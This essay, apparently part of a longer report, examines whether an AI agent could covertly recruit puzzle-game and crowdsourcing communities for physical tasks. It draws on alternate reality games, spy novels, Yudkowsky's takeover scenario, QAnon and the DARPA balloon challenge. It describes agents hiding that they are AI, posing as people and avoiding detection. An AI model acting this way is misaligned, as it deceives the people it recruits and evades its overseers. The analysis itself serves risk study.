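# Could an AI System Recruit Volunteer Communities as Unwitting Labor?

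## What is being asked, and where did the idea come from?

Online communities put a lot of unpaid effort into puzzles, invented mysteries and amateur investigations. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, email or online accounts. If an agent needed something done in the physical world, it might be able to post a puzzle and let a community do the work for pleasure instead of hiring someone.

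In a harmless case, a user asks an agent to write a guide to a city's old sundials. Sixty-year-old library records list fourteen in parks and churchyards, but the agent can't visit them to check. It opens an account on a local history forum, posts a riddle whose answer lies in the mottoes on the dials, and adds that nobody seems to have seen all fourteen. Over a weekend, thirty people visit the sites, take photographs and argue about the lettering. They solve the riddle by Sunday night, and the agent has the photographs it needs, two of which show empty plinths. Nobody on the forum knows that an AI wrote the riddle or that the photographs are for a guidebook.

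### Two ways of not knowing

Crowdsourcing means getting work done through an open call to many people, paid or unpaid. The sundial riddle also borrows from the alternate reality game (ARG), in which players work as a group to piece together a story told through real websites, messages, phone calls and places. *I Love Bees*, an ARG that promoted the video game *Halo 2* in 2004, began with a website that a mysterious intelligence seemed to have hacked. Whoever sets the tasks and steers the participants is called the organizer or, among ARG players, the puppet master.

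ARG players often start without knowing who is behind a game. The makers of *Perplex City* advertised their ARG with cryptic notices in newspapers, and some people suspected that MI5, the British security service, was recruiting. Adrian Hon, who helped design the game, recalls this in *What's behind the rise of teens spying for Russia?* (2026).

Participants are unwitting if they do the work willingly but don't know who set the task, don't know that it was an AI, or don't know what the work is for. The organizer and the purpose may both be hidden.

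| | Purpose known | Purpose hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Organizer known** | The sundial agent says that it is an AI and wants photographs for a guide (invented) | *Pokémon Go* players scanned places for the company Niantic; the scans helped train a model that now has military uses |
| **Organizer hidden** | The sundial agent poses as a retired teacher but is honest about the guide (invented) | Teenagers in Kharkiv photographed air defenses in what a Russian handler presented as a scavenger hunt |

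The *Pokémon Go* case, which comes from Hon, is complicated because the purpose of work can be decided after the work is done. Whatever Niantic had in mind when players made the scans, no player could have agreed to a use that came later. AI adds another complication to the bottom row, since participants might chat with an organizer every day, like it, and never learn that it isn't a person.

Other ways of getting help usually leave the helper knowing more. A hired worker knows that somebody is paying for the work, even if the buyer's reasons are obscure. Someone who takes a bribe knows they are being asked to break a duty. A blackmail victim knows about the threat, resents it and may go to the police. Political persuasion differs from all of these because it works by changing beliefs. In *When AI Agents Recruit*, Kenneth Yeo Yaoren (2026) worries about "agentic proselytisers", agents that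 find people vulnerable to radicalization, approach them through invented personas and draw them toward a cause through continuing personal conversation. Yeo argues that for this to work, the AI has to be persuasive and make credible first contact with each recruit. The sundial agent, by contrast, doesn't change anyone's beliefs, and people come to it.

Real cases mix the methods. A single message can offer money and appeal to a sense of adventure, as one does in the first of the two novels that set out the idea.

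### Vinge's chain and Stross's spy game

Vernor Vinge's novel *Rainbows End* (2006) is set in San Diego in 2025, where almost everyone wears displays that lay games over the streets. Juan Orozco, a schoolboy, is playing a dinosaur game when a giant lizard, another player in disguise, offers him "affiliate status" on a project. Juan is to befriend the elderly students at his school, some of whom used to be important, and find those who match a long list of criteria: retired politicians, bioscientists, parents of people who now hold such jobs. He will earn money for each answer that goes up the chain, and he can recruit others below him. The lizard does not know who wants the information, and tells Juan that whoever is at the top is "coy".

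Vinge then shows the rest of the chain, in which almost everyone lacks some of the facts. The lizard is one of Juan's teachers and works for Rabbit, a freelance fixer of unknown identity who meets clients as a cartoon rabbit. Rabbit works for three intelligence officers from India, Europe and Japan, who want local people to carry out physical acts in and around the city's biotech laboratories and want an intermediary to take the blame. Rabbit has not worked out what the job is for. Two of the officers believe they are hunting a mind-control weapon and do not know that the third, Alfred Vaz, is building it. This is decomposition, or splitting a job into parts small enough that no part shows what the whole is for. Rabbit's phrase for the method is "fool the market into cooperating".

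In *Rainbows End*, Robert Gu, a poet recovering from Alzheimer's disease, gets into the laboratories with some old friends under cover of a protest about the university library. In doing so, he "unwittingly becomes part of" the conspiracy, according to Macmillan's page for the book.

Rabbit may be an AI. Hon describes Rabbit as an agent who may or may not be one, and a European officer in Vinge's book guesses that Rabbit is a fourteen-year-old show-off. Either way, Rabbit is a contractor who is very good at finding people to carry out a human client's plan.

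Vinge's *Synthetic Serendipity* (2004), a story in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, contains an earlier version of the lizard scene. In it, the boy looks at the list of targets and says that they might be setting people up for blackmail, a detail the novel drops. The lizard had wondered whether he would notice. He takes the job anyway. Later he thinks about tracing the chain upward to see whether "Bad Guys" are involved and sends out some queries, but his teacher interrupts him. By the end of the day he has signed up two of the older students and is whistling on the way home, because he has coordinated something for the first time and the money has stopped mattering much. Vinge's recruit continues despite his suspicions because he finds the work satisfying.

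Vinge's crowds can also work against a conspirator. *Rainbows End* opens with hobbyists who spot an epidemic that Europe's disease agency missed. The intelligence officers have to plant false leads to keep amateur investigators from discovering their own operation.

In Charles Stross's novel *Halting State* (2007), the unwitting workers are unpaid. They play SPOOKS, a popular live-action game that casts them as secret agents. In a scene that Hon quotes at length, a player named Elaine gets a phone call from "Spooks Control", collects a parcel from her hotel lobby, walks ten minutes and sticks a plastic box to the front of a building. She thinks this is just a game, but British intelligence designed it and the errands are real espionage. One of the people behind SPOOKS explains that a surveillance team used to cost ten thousand euros a day, and that now there are "volunteers who'll pay us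 to let them do our leg work".

Two details in the scene matter as much as the premise. First, Elaine finds the game's realism so tedious that she is thinking of quitting, because real legwork consists of moving a package from one place to another. Second, her identity card carries a special endorsement because, rumor has it, the police held the first test players for a week before they understood that it was only a game. After that, the game served as a cover story that satisfied both the police and the players.

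Neither novel is evidence that the method works, because a novelist decides whether the players turn up. When Vinge put the full text of his book online for free, Boing Boing (2007) called its technology "half-predictive, half-allegorical", which is about how far it can be trusted. Stross gave up on a third book in his series partly because leaked documents had shown American intelligence at work inside the online game *World of Warcraft*. That parallel is loose, since watching players is very different from getting them to run errands. Russia's online recruitment of teenagers is a closer parallel, and the blog post *Distributed terrorism as ARG* (2026) calls it "pretty much the plot" of *Halting State*, but the organizers are people rather than an AI, and they usually pay their recruits.

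Hon thinks Stross's version needs very good game designers, which Russian recruiters do not have. Chatbots might partly compensate for this. They could hold a personal conversation with each player and raise the difficulty gradually, and Hon does not find it "at all impossible" that one could pass for a spy handler, at least with some people.

### Human hands in arguments about AI risk

Writers on AI risk started instead with an AI that has no body and asked how it could get anything done. The best-known early answer is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky complains that the word "intelligence" makes people picture a machine that is good at chess and forget skill at predicting and manipulating human beings. He then imagines an AI that has suddenly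 become much smarter than people and has little more than an internet connection. It designs biological molecules and orders them from commercial laboratories. To receive the parcels and combine the contents, it finds at least one person who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". It then builds its own tools, in perhaps a week, and no longer depends on anyone.

The third verb is the relevant one here. Yudkowsky does not say what the background story would be or why anyone would believe it. The human's part is one step in a list, and it requires only one person.

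The recruiting step also appears in later takeover arguments. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 online essay, Yudkowsky offers much the same sequence as a lower bound on what a superhuman AI could do. The AI bribes or persuades a human helper who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI, so in the table above, the AI is a hidden organizer. Critics have questioned whether the nanotechnology in this scenario is physically feasible, but that dispute doesn't affect the recruiting step, because an AI with a far more modest plan might also recruit someone for a physical task such as opening a parcel.

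None of these sources contains the whole idea. Vinge describes a possible AI and a crowd, but the crowd is paid. Stross describes volunteers who play for fun, but human spies are in charge. Yudkowsky describes an AI that uses deception, but it deceives one person rather than a community.

A puzzle hunt finally combined these ideas, as a joke, in 2024. Some attendees of LessOnline, a festival in Berkeley for readers of the forum LessWrong, played a hunt whose villain was an imaginary language model named Agendra Gloria Ingram. In the write-up, which is in the villain's voice, Ingram needs people to reassemble a model of the festival site to restore its powers. It first tries to hire people online, but nobody will solve puzzles for $10 an hour. So it makes a puzzle hunt, and the festival-goers spend nineteen hours on the last stage alone, unpaid and with very little sleep. One commenter welcomed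 the new AI overlord "whom I unwittingly helped install", but the credits name the human organizers and everyone knew the story was fiction, so no one was unwitting in any serious sense.

### Five conditions

For any of this to happen in earnest, five things must all hold:

1. The AI has a need that people can meet.
2. It can put the need as a task that people enjoy.
3. Enough people take the task up.
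4. Usable results come back.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

The first condition raises a question about motive. Yudkowsky uses the name "Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake" for the argument that because a superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, the future will be full of them. Similarly, an AI that could use a crowd may have no reason to. The reason might come from a user's ordinary request, as with the sundials, from a user who means harm, or from a goal the developers never intended.

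All five conditions must hold, so the overall chance is found by multiplying the chances of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold. Nobody has measured these chances, but if each were 80%, the overall chance would be about one in three, and if each were 50%, it would be about 3%. An agent can try again, and fifty independent attempts at 3% would bring the chance of at least one success to roughly 80%. That figure assumes that failures don't set the agent back or alert anyone. But people could notice fifty odd mysteries from related accounts, so each failure may make the fifth condition harder to meet.

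The conditions also conflict with one another. Elaine's boredom comes from the conflict between the second and the fourth, because a task may feel less like a game as it gets closer to useful work. Hiding the purpose protects an organizer but makes it harder to tell people what a good result looks like. A bigger crowd produces more answers but also includes more people who might ask who is behind the task.

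A single harmless success needs little of each. The sundial agent wanted something any passer-by could supply, a weekend was long enough, a blurred photograph did no harm, and nobody had a reason to intervene. A catastrophe needs far more. The crowd would have to supply something that the plan requires and that the AI could not more easily buy or do itself. People with the right skills or access might have to keep enjoying the task through weeks of dull or worrying steps. Their results would have to be correct, and the AI would need some means of verification, that is, of checking those results, perhaps without being able to look for itself. Throughout that time, participants, moderators, police and the AI's developers would have to miss the plan or act too late.

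The number of people is the only requirement that need not grow. Yudkowsky's scenario needs just one helper, so the third condition is easy to meet. Success then depends almost entirely on the fourth and fifth conditions; the helper must do the task correctly and tell nobody who would object.

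## How do alternate reality games get players to act?

ARG designers have persuaded strangers to fold paper cranes, decode lute music and wait beside payphones at set times, usually without paying them and often without telling them what to do. Many of their methods go back to *The Beast*, which a small team at Microsoft made in 2001 to promote Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*.

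### How *The Beast* worked

The game began with what looked like a mistake in the film's trailer. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *2001*, a history of the game, the credits listed a "Sentient Machine Therapist" named Jeanine Salla. Two days later, someone using the name ClaviusBase wrote to the fan site Ain't It Cool News and suggested searching for her. The search led to a network of websites set in the year 2142, and from there to phone numbers, email addresses and a fictional murder. Hon (2020) reports in *What ARGs Can Teach Us About QAnon* that traffic reached 25 million hits by the end of the day. Hon adds that the designers more or less admitted to being ClaviusBase. That would make ClaviusBase a sock puppet, a false online identity used to support its owner's position, which the designers used to direct fans to a clue they had planted themselves.

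They also made the mystery too big for one person. Solving it took binary, Morse code, biology, a Japanese mobile phone and some Kannada, a language of southern India. Sean Stewart, the lead writer, says in Game Developer's *The Birth of ARGs* that a puzzle easy enough for one person would have been irrelevant on the web. The difficulty also made people feel needed, because anyone with an odd skill might be the one the group was looking for that day. Hon thinks many people's lives lack that feeling.

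Players therefore needed a place to pool what they found. They set up the Cloudmakers, a Yahoo mailing list named after a boat in the story, which grew to about 7,000 members. Hon, a moderator, wrote a novel-length guide to the game instead of studying for his degree. Elan Lee, the lead designer, had drawn up a three-month schedule that sorted the puzzles by difficulty, including some whose answers the team expected to have to give away. Lee says the Cloudmakers solved all of them on the first day, while Stewart says players went through weeks' worth of material within three days. The plan was useless by either account, so the team threw out its documents after the first week and realized it would have to double the amount of new material.

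The workforce was much smaller than the membership, though. A core group followed the whole mystery and usually solved new puzzles before most other members had seen them.

The designers kept players interested by reading the list closely and writing the players' actions into the story. When players noticed that two minor characters had the same stock photograph, the designers invented a robot double to explain it. They also created Loki, a rogue AI that fed on nightmares, without deciding how to get rid of it. The Cloudmakers built a database of bad dreams from hundreds of members and publicized it to lure Loki. Within 48 hours, the designers had killed Loki off in a short film whose narration they assembled from the players' dreams.

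Players also did some real work for the designers. Stewart's team was too busy to keep track of its own invented world, so it looked up facts in the encyclopedia that the Cloudmakers had written for one another without being asked.

Throughout, the makers refused to admit that there was a game. It had no title, rules or official site, and a television advertisement flashed the words "This is not a game" in red. Players knew it was fiction, because the story was full of killer robots. Jane McGonigal argues in *A Real Little Game*, which draws on players' posts and interviews with the designers, that they pretended to believe because pretending made the game better. Early on, one player used a public register of website owners to list 22 of the game's sites, only six of which anyone had found through clues. Many other players objected and agreed not to peek behind "the curtain". Lee recalls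 that when players traced the game to Microsoft, they worried for a few hours that Bill Gates was controlling their minds. Then they decided to carry on as if they didn't know.

The players themselves protected the secret, which would be very useful to a hidden organizer. But these players had found out that the organizer was a software company and could guess that it wanted to sell them something. They might have been less relaxed about an organizer they couldn't identify.

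Players also stopped when the game seemed to involve a real person. Lee's team set up a fake email account in the name of a Microsoft executive, leaked hints to the password and waited for players to break in. Several did, but none used what they found or mentioned it to the group. Lee guessed that they thought they had "accidentally done something real".

McGonigal reports that after a public talk in 2003, a researcher worried that players of such games might one day unwittingly serve "some not-so-nice factions". This is close to the idea behind SPOOKS, the game in Stross's novel, which came out four years later. McGonigal replies that players know they are playing. That is a good response to the fear that games make people delusional, but it doesn't address the researcher's worry. Stross's Elaine knows that she is playing SPOOKS but is mistaken about what the game is for.

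### 210 coordinates and no instructions

In 2004 several of the same people, now at 42 Entertainment, gave the players of *I Love Bees* a task without instructions. A trailer for *Halo 2* briefly showed the address of a fictional beekeeper's website, which seemed to have been hacked. The beekeeper's niece asked visitors for help, exchanged nearly a hundred emails with them and then disappeared. In place of the site's recipes, players found 210 pairs of GPS coordinates. Each pair had a time of day attached, three or four minutes after the one before, and a clock was counting down to August 24. Unlike participants in the 2009 DARPA Network Challenge, who knew they were looking for ten red balloons, the players had to work out what the task was.

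McGonigal had joined the design team by then to follow the players' discussions, and *Why I Love Bees* (McGonigal, 2007) quotes dozens of their theories. One player read the three-minute and four-minute gaps as the dots and dashes of Morse code. Another changed the longitudes from negative to positive and found that every point landed in China. Others tried Bible verses, star maps and anagrams of city names. One ruled out military aircraft after calculating that getting between the first two points in the time allowed would require flying at Mach 7.

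About 4,000 players who called themselves the Beekeepers wrote 2,850 forum posts to keep track of this one puzzle. They split into three teams. One did arithmetic on the numbers, another looked for something the places had in common, and the third thought everyone should simply turn up. Many players had more or less dismissed that idea because some of the places were on private property and one was in a forest.

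After days of fruitless theorizing, one player asked others to visit every location. This gave a job to members who had only been reading. A player near Kissimmee, Florida, was pleased to "stop being a lurker and help". At first the scouting produced more wrong answers, as people reported that the coordinates all pointed to Chinese restaurants, mailboxes, video game stores or public libraries. Then someone noticed how many of the locations were in malls, stores and airports, and wondered whether the coordinates pointed to public phones. That fitted the story, in which the supposed hacker was a damaged AI, stranded on Earth, trying to find its voice and put itself back together with the players' help.

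Players took about two weeks to reach agreement. *The Puppet Master Problem* (McGonigal, 2008) reports that on August 24, groups of a dozen or more turned up at nearly all of the 210 locations with laptops, cameras and lists of one another's phone numbers. Payphones rang at the listed times. Anyone who correctly answered a recorded question heard a short piece of a radio drama, and players caught all thirty pieces.

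This is the best evidence that an ambiguous request can move a crowd into the physical world, but the headline numbers measure online activity. The usual figure of 600,000 players comes from 42 Entertainment's own web traffic data, and McGonigal also counted a million forum posts in the first ten weeks. A dozen people at each of 210 phones comes to only about 2,500, which is less than half a percent of 600,000, and even twice as many would be under one percent. The players could also have missed most of the calls and still finished the story, because the 210 phones gave them an average of seven chances to catch each of the thirty pieces of drama.

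Later tasks left less room for error. Over the following weeks the designers placed more than 40,000 calls to over 1,000 payphones. In one mission, an actress phoned a player, asked for a five-word personal phrase and said that she would soon call another payphone somewhere in the world, where whoever answered would have to repeat it. The designers planned to shorten the interval with each call, from an hour to fifteen seconds. They expected the players to fail and had written responses for that, but the players never did. The players knew who lived near which phone, predicted which phones were likely to ring, and had hundreds of people at home calling hundreds of people in the field. By then they had been practicing together for weeks, unlike a crowd that has just formed around a new riddle.

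### What a puppet master can't control

McGonigal calls games like this "power plays". A player who refuses a mission is no longer playing, and the organizer decides where players go, when they go and what they do there. The designers read everything the players write, while the players often don't know who the designers are or what they want. Players came up with the name "puppet master" for the designers, and McGonigal thinks that being told exactly what to do is part of the pleasure for people whose lives are otherwise full of options.

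This power is limited because players decide what an instruction means. In January 2002, McGonigal helped run an eighty-player session of the Go Game, in which teams race around a city carrying out missions they receive by phone. Just before the start, a colleague tried to liven up the welcome message by adding that it was time to "drop your pants and dance". Half a dozen players began unbuckling their belts. Soon most of them were dancing in their underwear in a San Francisco park and photographing one another to prove they had completed the mission. The organizers, watching from their hiding places, felt unable to intervene.

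The same kind of misreading can draw in people outside the game. Another Go Game mission required a team to hang a banner from a hard-to-reach overpass. In a hotel lobby, the players mistook an employee for an actor planted by the organizers. He declined to help, but they persisted because they knew that planted actors sometimes pretended to be reluctant, and he eventually led them through a staff exit to the spot they needed. McGonigal, who had written that day's game, had put no one in the hotel. The mission ended well, but a player who treats a refusal as part of the script is worrying when the request is less innocent.

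In *QAnon resembles the games I design*, Reed Berkowitz (2021) describes one of his early games, in which players went into a basement to look for an easy clue. Three scraps of wood on the floor happened to form an arrow that pointed at a blank wall. The players refused to go further until they had worked out what the arrow meant, and some were picking up crowbars to open the wall when the organizers stepped in. Berkowitz calls this apophenia, the habit of seeing meaningful patterns in unrelated things. It was reasonable for the players to follow the arrow, since they had come to find clues.

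Designers mostly deal with this by changing the plan. When *I Love Bees* launched, its designers had made only about 60% of its content. They designed each week's payphone missions on a Monday night, after hearing McGonigal's report on what the players had been doing. McGonigal describes this as the players "directing us to direct them better". When players assumed that clusters of coordinates meant a contest between cities, the designers gave them one, and when players brought musical instruments, the designers gave them a mission to play together over the phones.

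It works because an entertainer can be happy with many different outcomes. Hon had less freedom with *Perplex City*, which ended in a hunt for a buried $200,000 prize and was funded by puzzle cards released on a strict timetable. Cryptic messages sent players after false leads while they ignored whole parts of the story, and if they had taken too long, the company might have run out of money. Hon therefore began with puzzles that were too hard and released hints as needed, since a designer can make a hard puzzle easier but can't make an easy one harder. Hon also describes a long tradition of designers joining players' forums under false names to plant clues and nudge people along. Organizers can steer players, but only if they give the game constant attention and know what the right answer looks like.

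### When the mystery is real

Terrorists attacked New York and Washington on September 11, 2001, about seven weeks after *The Beast* ended. *'This Is Not a Game'*, Anamary's class summary of an earlier paper by McGonigal, describes Cloudmakers who felt that the game had given them the skills to solve the attacks and who started threads with titles such as "The Darkest Puzzle". The moderators called this dangerous and stopped it. ARG players still say that the Cloudmakers tried to solve 9/11, which Hon says is completely false. He says that a few people suggested it and the group quickly shut the idea down. Hon was one of the moderators and has a reason to defend them. But in both accounts the community's own leaders stepped in without help from the designers or the police, so a crowd without moderators might have gone ahead.

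Ten years after 9/11, somebody did make an ARG about the attacks, called *The Darkest Puzzle*. Its questions included whether the attack on the Pentagon had happened at all (Tubefilter, *Is it OK to Turn 9/11 into an Alternate Reality Game?*, 2011), which made it hard to tell the game from a conspiracy theory.

QAnon raises the same problem on a far larger scale. It grew out of anonymous posts by "Q", supposedly a senior government insider, who falsely claimed that Donald Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of Satan-worshiping child abusers. The posts were often cryptic hints, and followers were told to do their own research. Berkowitz compares QAnon to an ARG in a mirror. A game designer sees the arrow on the basement floor as a problem because the game has a real solution somewhere else. Q had no real solution, so every false pattern was a success. In a 2020 essay excerpted by Boing Boing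 (2020), Berkowitz suggests the term "guided apophenia", because Q already had the conclusion in mind and hinted at it. People are also more attached to conclusions they think they reached themselves.

Some followers took a tweet by James Comey, the former FBI director, as a coded warning of an attack on a school fund-raiser in California. They phoned the school, the police and the FBI, and the organizers cancelled the event because they feared believers would come to guard it. Other followers joined the mob at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Berkowitz points out that nobody had planned anything for them there.

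Hon finds much of the comparison convincing, but notes that QAnon followers had no equivalent of the Cloudmakers' rule that any speculative post must have "SPEC" in its subject line. The rule let others ignore speculation, and without one, QAnon followers came to treat guesses as facts. Hon also notes that Q, as far as anyone knows, had no deadline, budget or particular goal, so a misreading did no harm to Q's plans and kept followers busy. This difference matters most for an AI agent with a job to get done. Ambiguity suits an organizer who is content with whatever the crowd does, but an agent that needs photographs of fourteen particular sundials would lose time to every false lead, as *Perplex City* did.

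But Hon does not think that QAnon is an ARG, or that ARGs had much to do with it. *Dangerous Games*, a conference paper by another ARG designer, quotes him from a 2020 question-and-answer session. Hon saw only a "family resemblance", since most people have never played an ARG, and thought something like QAnon would have happened without ARGs. Joe Matheny, who created *Ong's Hat*, a forerunner of the genre from the 1980s, disagrees. In 2000 he found conspiracy theorists camped on his front lawn because they believed the story was true, and he says he has since watched the form turn into a propaganda tool.

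This dispute is about influence, and either side could be right without changing what QAnon shows about crowds. A more serious difficulty is that Q had a lot of help. Berkowitz thinks QAnon could not have worked without a much larger disinformation campaign around it, and Hon points to deep distrust of the authorities. Followers also thought they were saving children, which justifies far more than solving a puzzle does. The Capitol riot therefore doesn't show that a stranger could have caused it with cryptic posts alone. Berkowitz also thinks people can't play a game without knowing they are playing one, and that Q was simply manipulating them.

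Around the end of 2011, a group that has never been identified began recruiting codebreakers through very difficult online puzzles under the name Cicada 3301. Hon says the puzzles have a lot in common with the games his company makes, except that designers usually make such games for money and nobody can tell how Cicada was funded. Some people believe Hon was responsible because he worked on a puzzle about cicadas for a 2011 BBC mathematics series, but he calls this a big coincidence. Cicada suggests that skilled people will work on puzzles without knowing who set them or why. It provides little evidence of whether an organizer can get anything useful out of them, because its purpose, if it had one, is unknown.

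### Games that few people played

These games are all famous because they worked. A game that nobody notices leaves no forum archive or case study, so the share of ARGs that attract a crowd could be very small. The best-documented failures are commercial products, because someone was tracking their customer numbers.

The characters in *Majestic*, a conspiracy thriller launched in the same year as *The Beast*, contacted players by phone, fax, email and instant message. The game cost $10 a month, and reportedly fewer than 14,000 people subscribed, far below projections. In *What's behind the rise of teens spying for Russia?*, Hon recalls that players wanted more to do and found it inconvenient when a character rang during a meeting. *CodeRunner*, an iPhone spy game from 2012, sent players to real places to "hack" cameras and cash machines. It cost only $2 but also failed. Players mostly walked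 somewhere and pressed a button, the missions became repetitive, and some places were impossible to reach. Hon downloaded it at launch. The first mission was to walk down the road, but it was a rainy evening, so Hon closed the app and never opened it again.

The successful games also started with advantages that money had bought. *The Beast* had a Spielberg trailer, national television advertisements and less than a million dollars from the film's marketing funds, and *I Love Bees* had the fans of one of the world's biggest video games. By the 2010s, enthusiasm for ARGs had faded, partly because they were expensive and hard to sell beyond a niche audience. An AI that could write the websites and play the characters might remove much of the cost, but it would still have to find players. The sundial agent finds them by posting on a forum where people already care about local history.

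Even a small game can get a player to travel to a real place. PC Gamer's *How a spooky game about being alone on a server launched an accidental ARG* describes the puzzles around *No Players Online*, an independent horror game. Its developer, Pype, found the difficulty almost impossible to judge because players either solved a puzzle within an hour or gave up and extracted the answers from the game's files. The last puzzle produced the coordinates of a forest in Belgium. Someone solved it with the help of cryptic hints in Pype's Discord status, went to the forest and found a poem on a piece of paper.

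## How well do volunteer crowds search and investigate?

Game designers know the answers to their own puzzles, but an AI agent that turned to a crowd would usually lack the answer, as the sundial agent did. Contests and investigations in which people had to find something out are therefore a better guide than games to what an agent could expect from a crowd.

### Ten red balloons

On December 5, 2009, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) put up ten red weather balloons, each eight feet across, in parks around the United States. It offered $40,000 to whoever first reported where all ten were. DARPA had announced this Network Challenge five weeks earlier to see how fast people could organize through social networks. An analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency thought the problem was impossible by conventional methods, and DARPA was prepared to keep the contest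 open for a week. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) located all ten balloons in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

The MIT team had heard about the contest only a few days before. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) reports that the team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours, while DARPA's project report (2010) gives almost 5,400. DARPA also estimates that 350,000 people took part, but this includes anyone who knew about the contest and would have reported a balloon. Between 50 and 100 teams made a serious attempt. According to DARPA (2011), 58 teams found at least two balloons and only 19 found more than five.

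The teams tried very different methods. The table draws on DARPA's interviews with competitors and on *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (Tang, Cebrian and colleagues, 2011), which compares three teams.

| Team | Method | Balloons |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | Promised money to finders and to the people who recruited them | 10 |
| Georgia Tech | Publicized a website for three weeks and pledged the prize to the Red Cross | 9 |
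| George Hotz, a famous hacker | Asked almost 50,000 Twitter followers an hour before the start, then traded with other teams | 8 |
| iSchools, from five universities | Emailed students and alumni, and searched Twitter and rivals' websites | 6 |
| iNeighbors | Relied on an existing neighborhood-watch network | 5 |
| Spot Big Red | Made videos with a catchy song and promised payouts | 1 |
| Harvard Business School | Emailed alumni and got a story on ABC News's website | 0 |

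A large audience wasn't enough. The Harvard team's leader claimed almost two million "impressions" but later admitted thinking too much about marketing and too little about what to do on the day. The iSchools team's appeal to students and alumni produced one balloon, and the team found its other five by reading people's public posts.

### Why it paid to tell a friend

The MIT team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The first person to report a balloon's correct location would get $2,000, whoever had invited that person would get $1,000, the next person up the chain would get $500, and so on. Because each payment was half the previous one, the total would stay below $4,000 however long the chain. A chain of four people would cost $3,750, and the team promised the remaining $250 to charity. The longest chains of invitations reached about 15 people. If the last person in a chain of 15 had found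 a balloon, the first would have earned 12 cents.

In a talk quoted in *What's behind the rise of teens spying for Russia?*, Riley Crane, who led the MIT team, points out that people who hear about an ordinary finder's reward have a good reason to keep quiet about it, because anyone they tell becomes a rival. Under MIT's rule, when someone found a balloon, the person who had told them about the reward was paid too. This gave people who couldn't possibly see a balloon a reason to join, and about a third of the tweets about the team came from outside the United States.

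Pickard and colleagues also analyze a harder case, in which the group is certain to find the balloon and every new searcher lowers everyone else's chance of being the one who finds it. Suppose three people are looking for one balloon, and two of them, Ann and Ben, each have one friend they could tell. All searchers are equally likely to find it.

- If neither tells, each has a one-in-three chance of $2,000, which is worth $667 on average.
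- If only Ann tells, there are four searchers. Her own chance is now worth $500, but she also has a one-in-four chance of the $1,000 recruiter's reward. Her total is $750, and Ben's falls to $500.
- If both tell, each can expect $600.

Ann and Ben each do better by telling a friend, whether or not the other does. But both would have been better off if both had kept quiet. The organizer benefits from this prisoner's dilemma because the news keeps spreading. Pickard and colleagues prove that no one in a larger network can gain by being the only person to keep quiet, as long as nobody heads more than half of the network.

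But the reward rule did not make the recruiting self-sustaining. Each member brought in an average of 0.8 others, so each round of recruits was smaller than the last. That was still better than in an earlier study, where people who earned rewards for recommending an online newsletter brought in only 0.26 others each. MIT's network was made up of 845 separate trees of recruits, which averaged about five people each, although one had 602. The team therefore needed hundreds of people to start trees, and publicity helped to supply them.

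DARPA doubted that MIT's and Georgia Tech's strategies gave them a decisive advantage over other teams. It thought both teams stood out mainly for their media coverage, which included a CNN interview with the MIT team on the day of the contest. DARPA's own website averaged about 1,000 visits a day until *The New York Times* ran a story, after which daily visits rose to as many as 20,000. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) reviews ten such challenges and lists the need for mass media among the unexpected lessons of three. An AI agent with a new forum account would lack MIT's name recognition and CNN coverage.

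The money also mattered less than it might seem. Even if the team had paid out the whole $40,000, its 4,400 recruits would have received an average of about $9 each. DARPA concluded that the fun of the contest may have mattered as much as the prize, and suggested running it again without a prize. Hon knows of no project that has tried this, except possibly in Russia's case.

The MIT team suspected that its method would work only if people felt they were supporting something good, because inviting a friend amounts to endorsing the cause. DARPA agreed that any doubt about the purpose would make people more reluctant to join and recruit. This would hinder an organizer who hides the real purpose without offering a believable innocent one.

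### Sorting real balloons from fake ones

The MIT team received more than 200 reports of balloons, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. Manuel Cebrian, a member of the team, later said that filtering out misinformation was the real challenge. He explains in *High-tech analysis of a 2011 DARPA Challenge* that he had said little about this at the time because he wanted to promote the reward scheme.

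Some false reports were honest mistakes about other red balloons, but many came from rival teams. The Nerdfighters, fans of a popular video blog, had 2,000 people looking for balloons and another 3,000 monitoring other teams' messages and spreading misinformation. Someone flew a decoy balloon in Royal Oak, Michigan, with a fake DARPA official beside it. Georgia Tech's map showed a cluster of balloons around the Great Lakes until the team noticed that all the reports came from one internet address in Erie, Pennsylvania. Seconds later, a team member recalls in Communications of the ACM, someone with an Erie phone number left a muffled message about a balloon at the Mall of America, which is in Minnesota. Well-meaning people who believed false reports then repeated them.

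The MIT team had no time to build sorting software, so people read the reports and looked for inconsistencies. Several people usually reported each real balloon, and they described its location differently, such as by address, crossroads or nearby landmark. Fake balloons often had several reports too, but these tended to give the location in the same form. The team also compared each sender's internet address with the balloon's reported location.

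Photographs helped because DARPA had kept secret that each balloon had an attendant and a DARPA banner, and most forgers left these out. Scientific American reported that one picture of a balloon over Brown University was a doctored copy of a photo from DARPA's website. Georgia Tech phoned people who reported balloons, reasoning that it is harder to lie in conversation, and called nearby businesses to ask them to look. Teams that could send someone to check a report usually had an answer within two hours.

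Teams in the contest could also submit guesses to DARPA's website and learn which ones were right, so a wrong guess did little harm. An agent trying to find out something nobody had yet established would have no such way to check its answers.

Paying for results gave people another way to cheat. Someone who found a balloon could invent a recruiter and collect $3,000 instead of $2,000, or invent a long chain of recruiters and collect almost the full $4,000. Pickard and colleagues found no successful case of this, perhaps because the contest ended before people thought of it.

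### Moving targets and a sabotaged jigsaw

In the Tag Challenge, which the US State Department funded, teams searched for people. On March 31, 2012, five volunteers playing jewel thieves spent twelve hours going about an ordinary day in T-shirts with the contest's logo, one in each of Stockholm, London, Bratislava, New York and Washington. The organizers offered $5,000 to the team that did best at finding and photographing the suspects, and released a single mugshot for each city at 8 a.m. local time.

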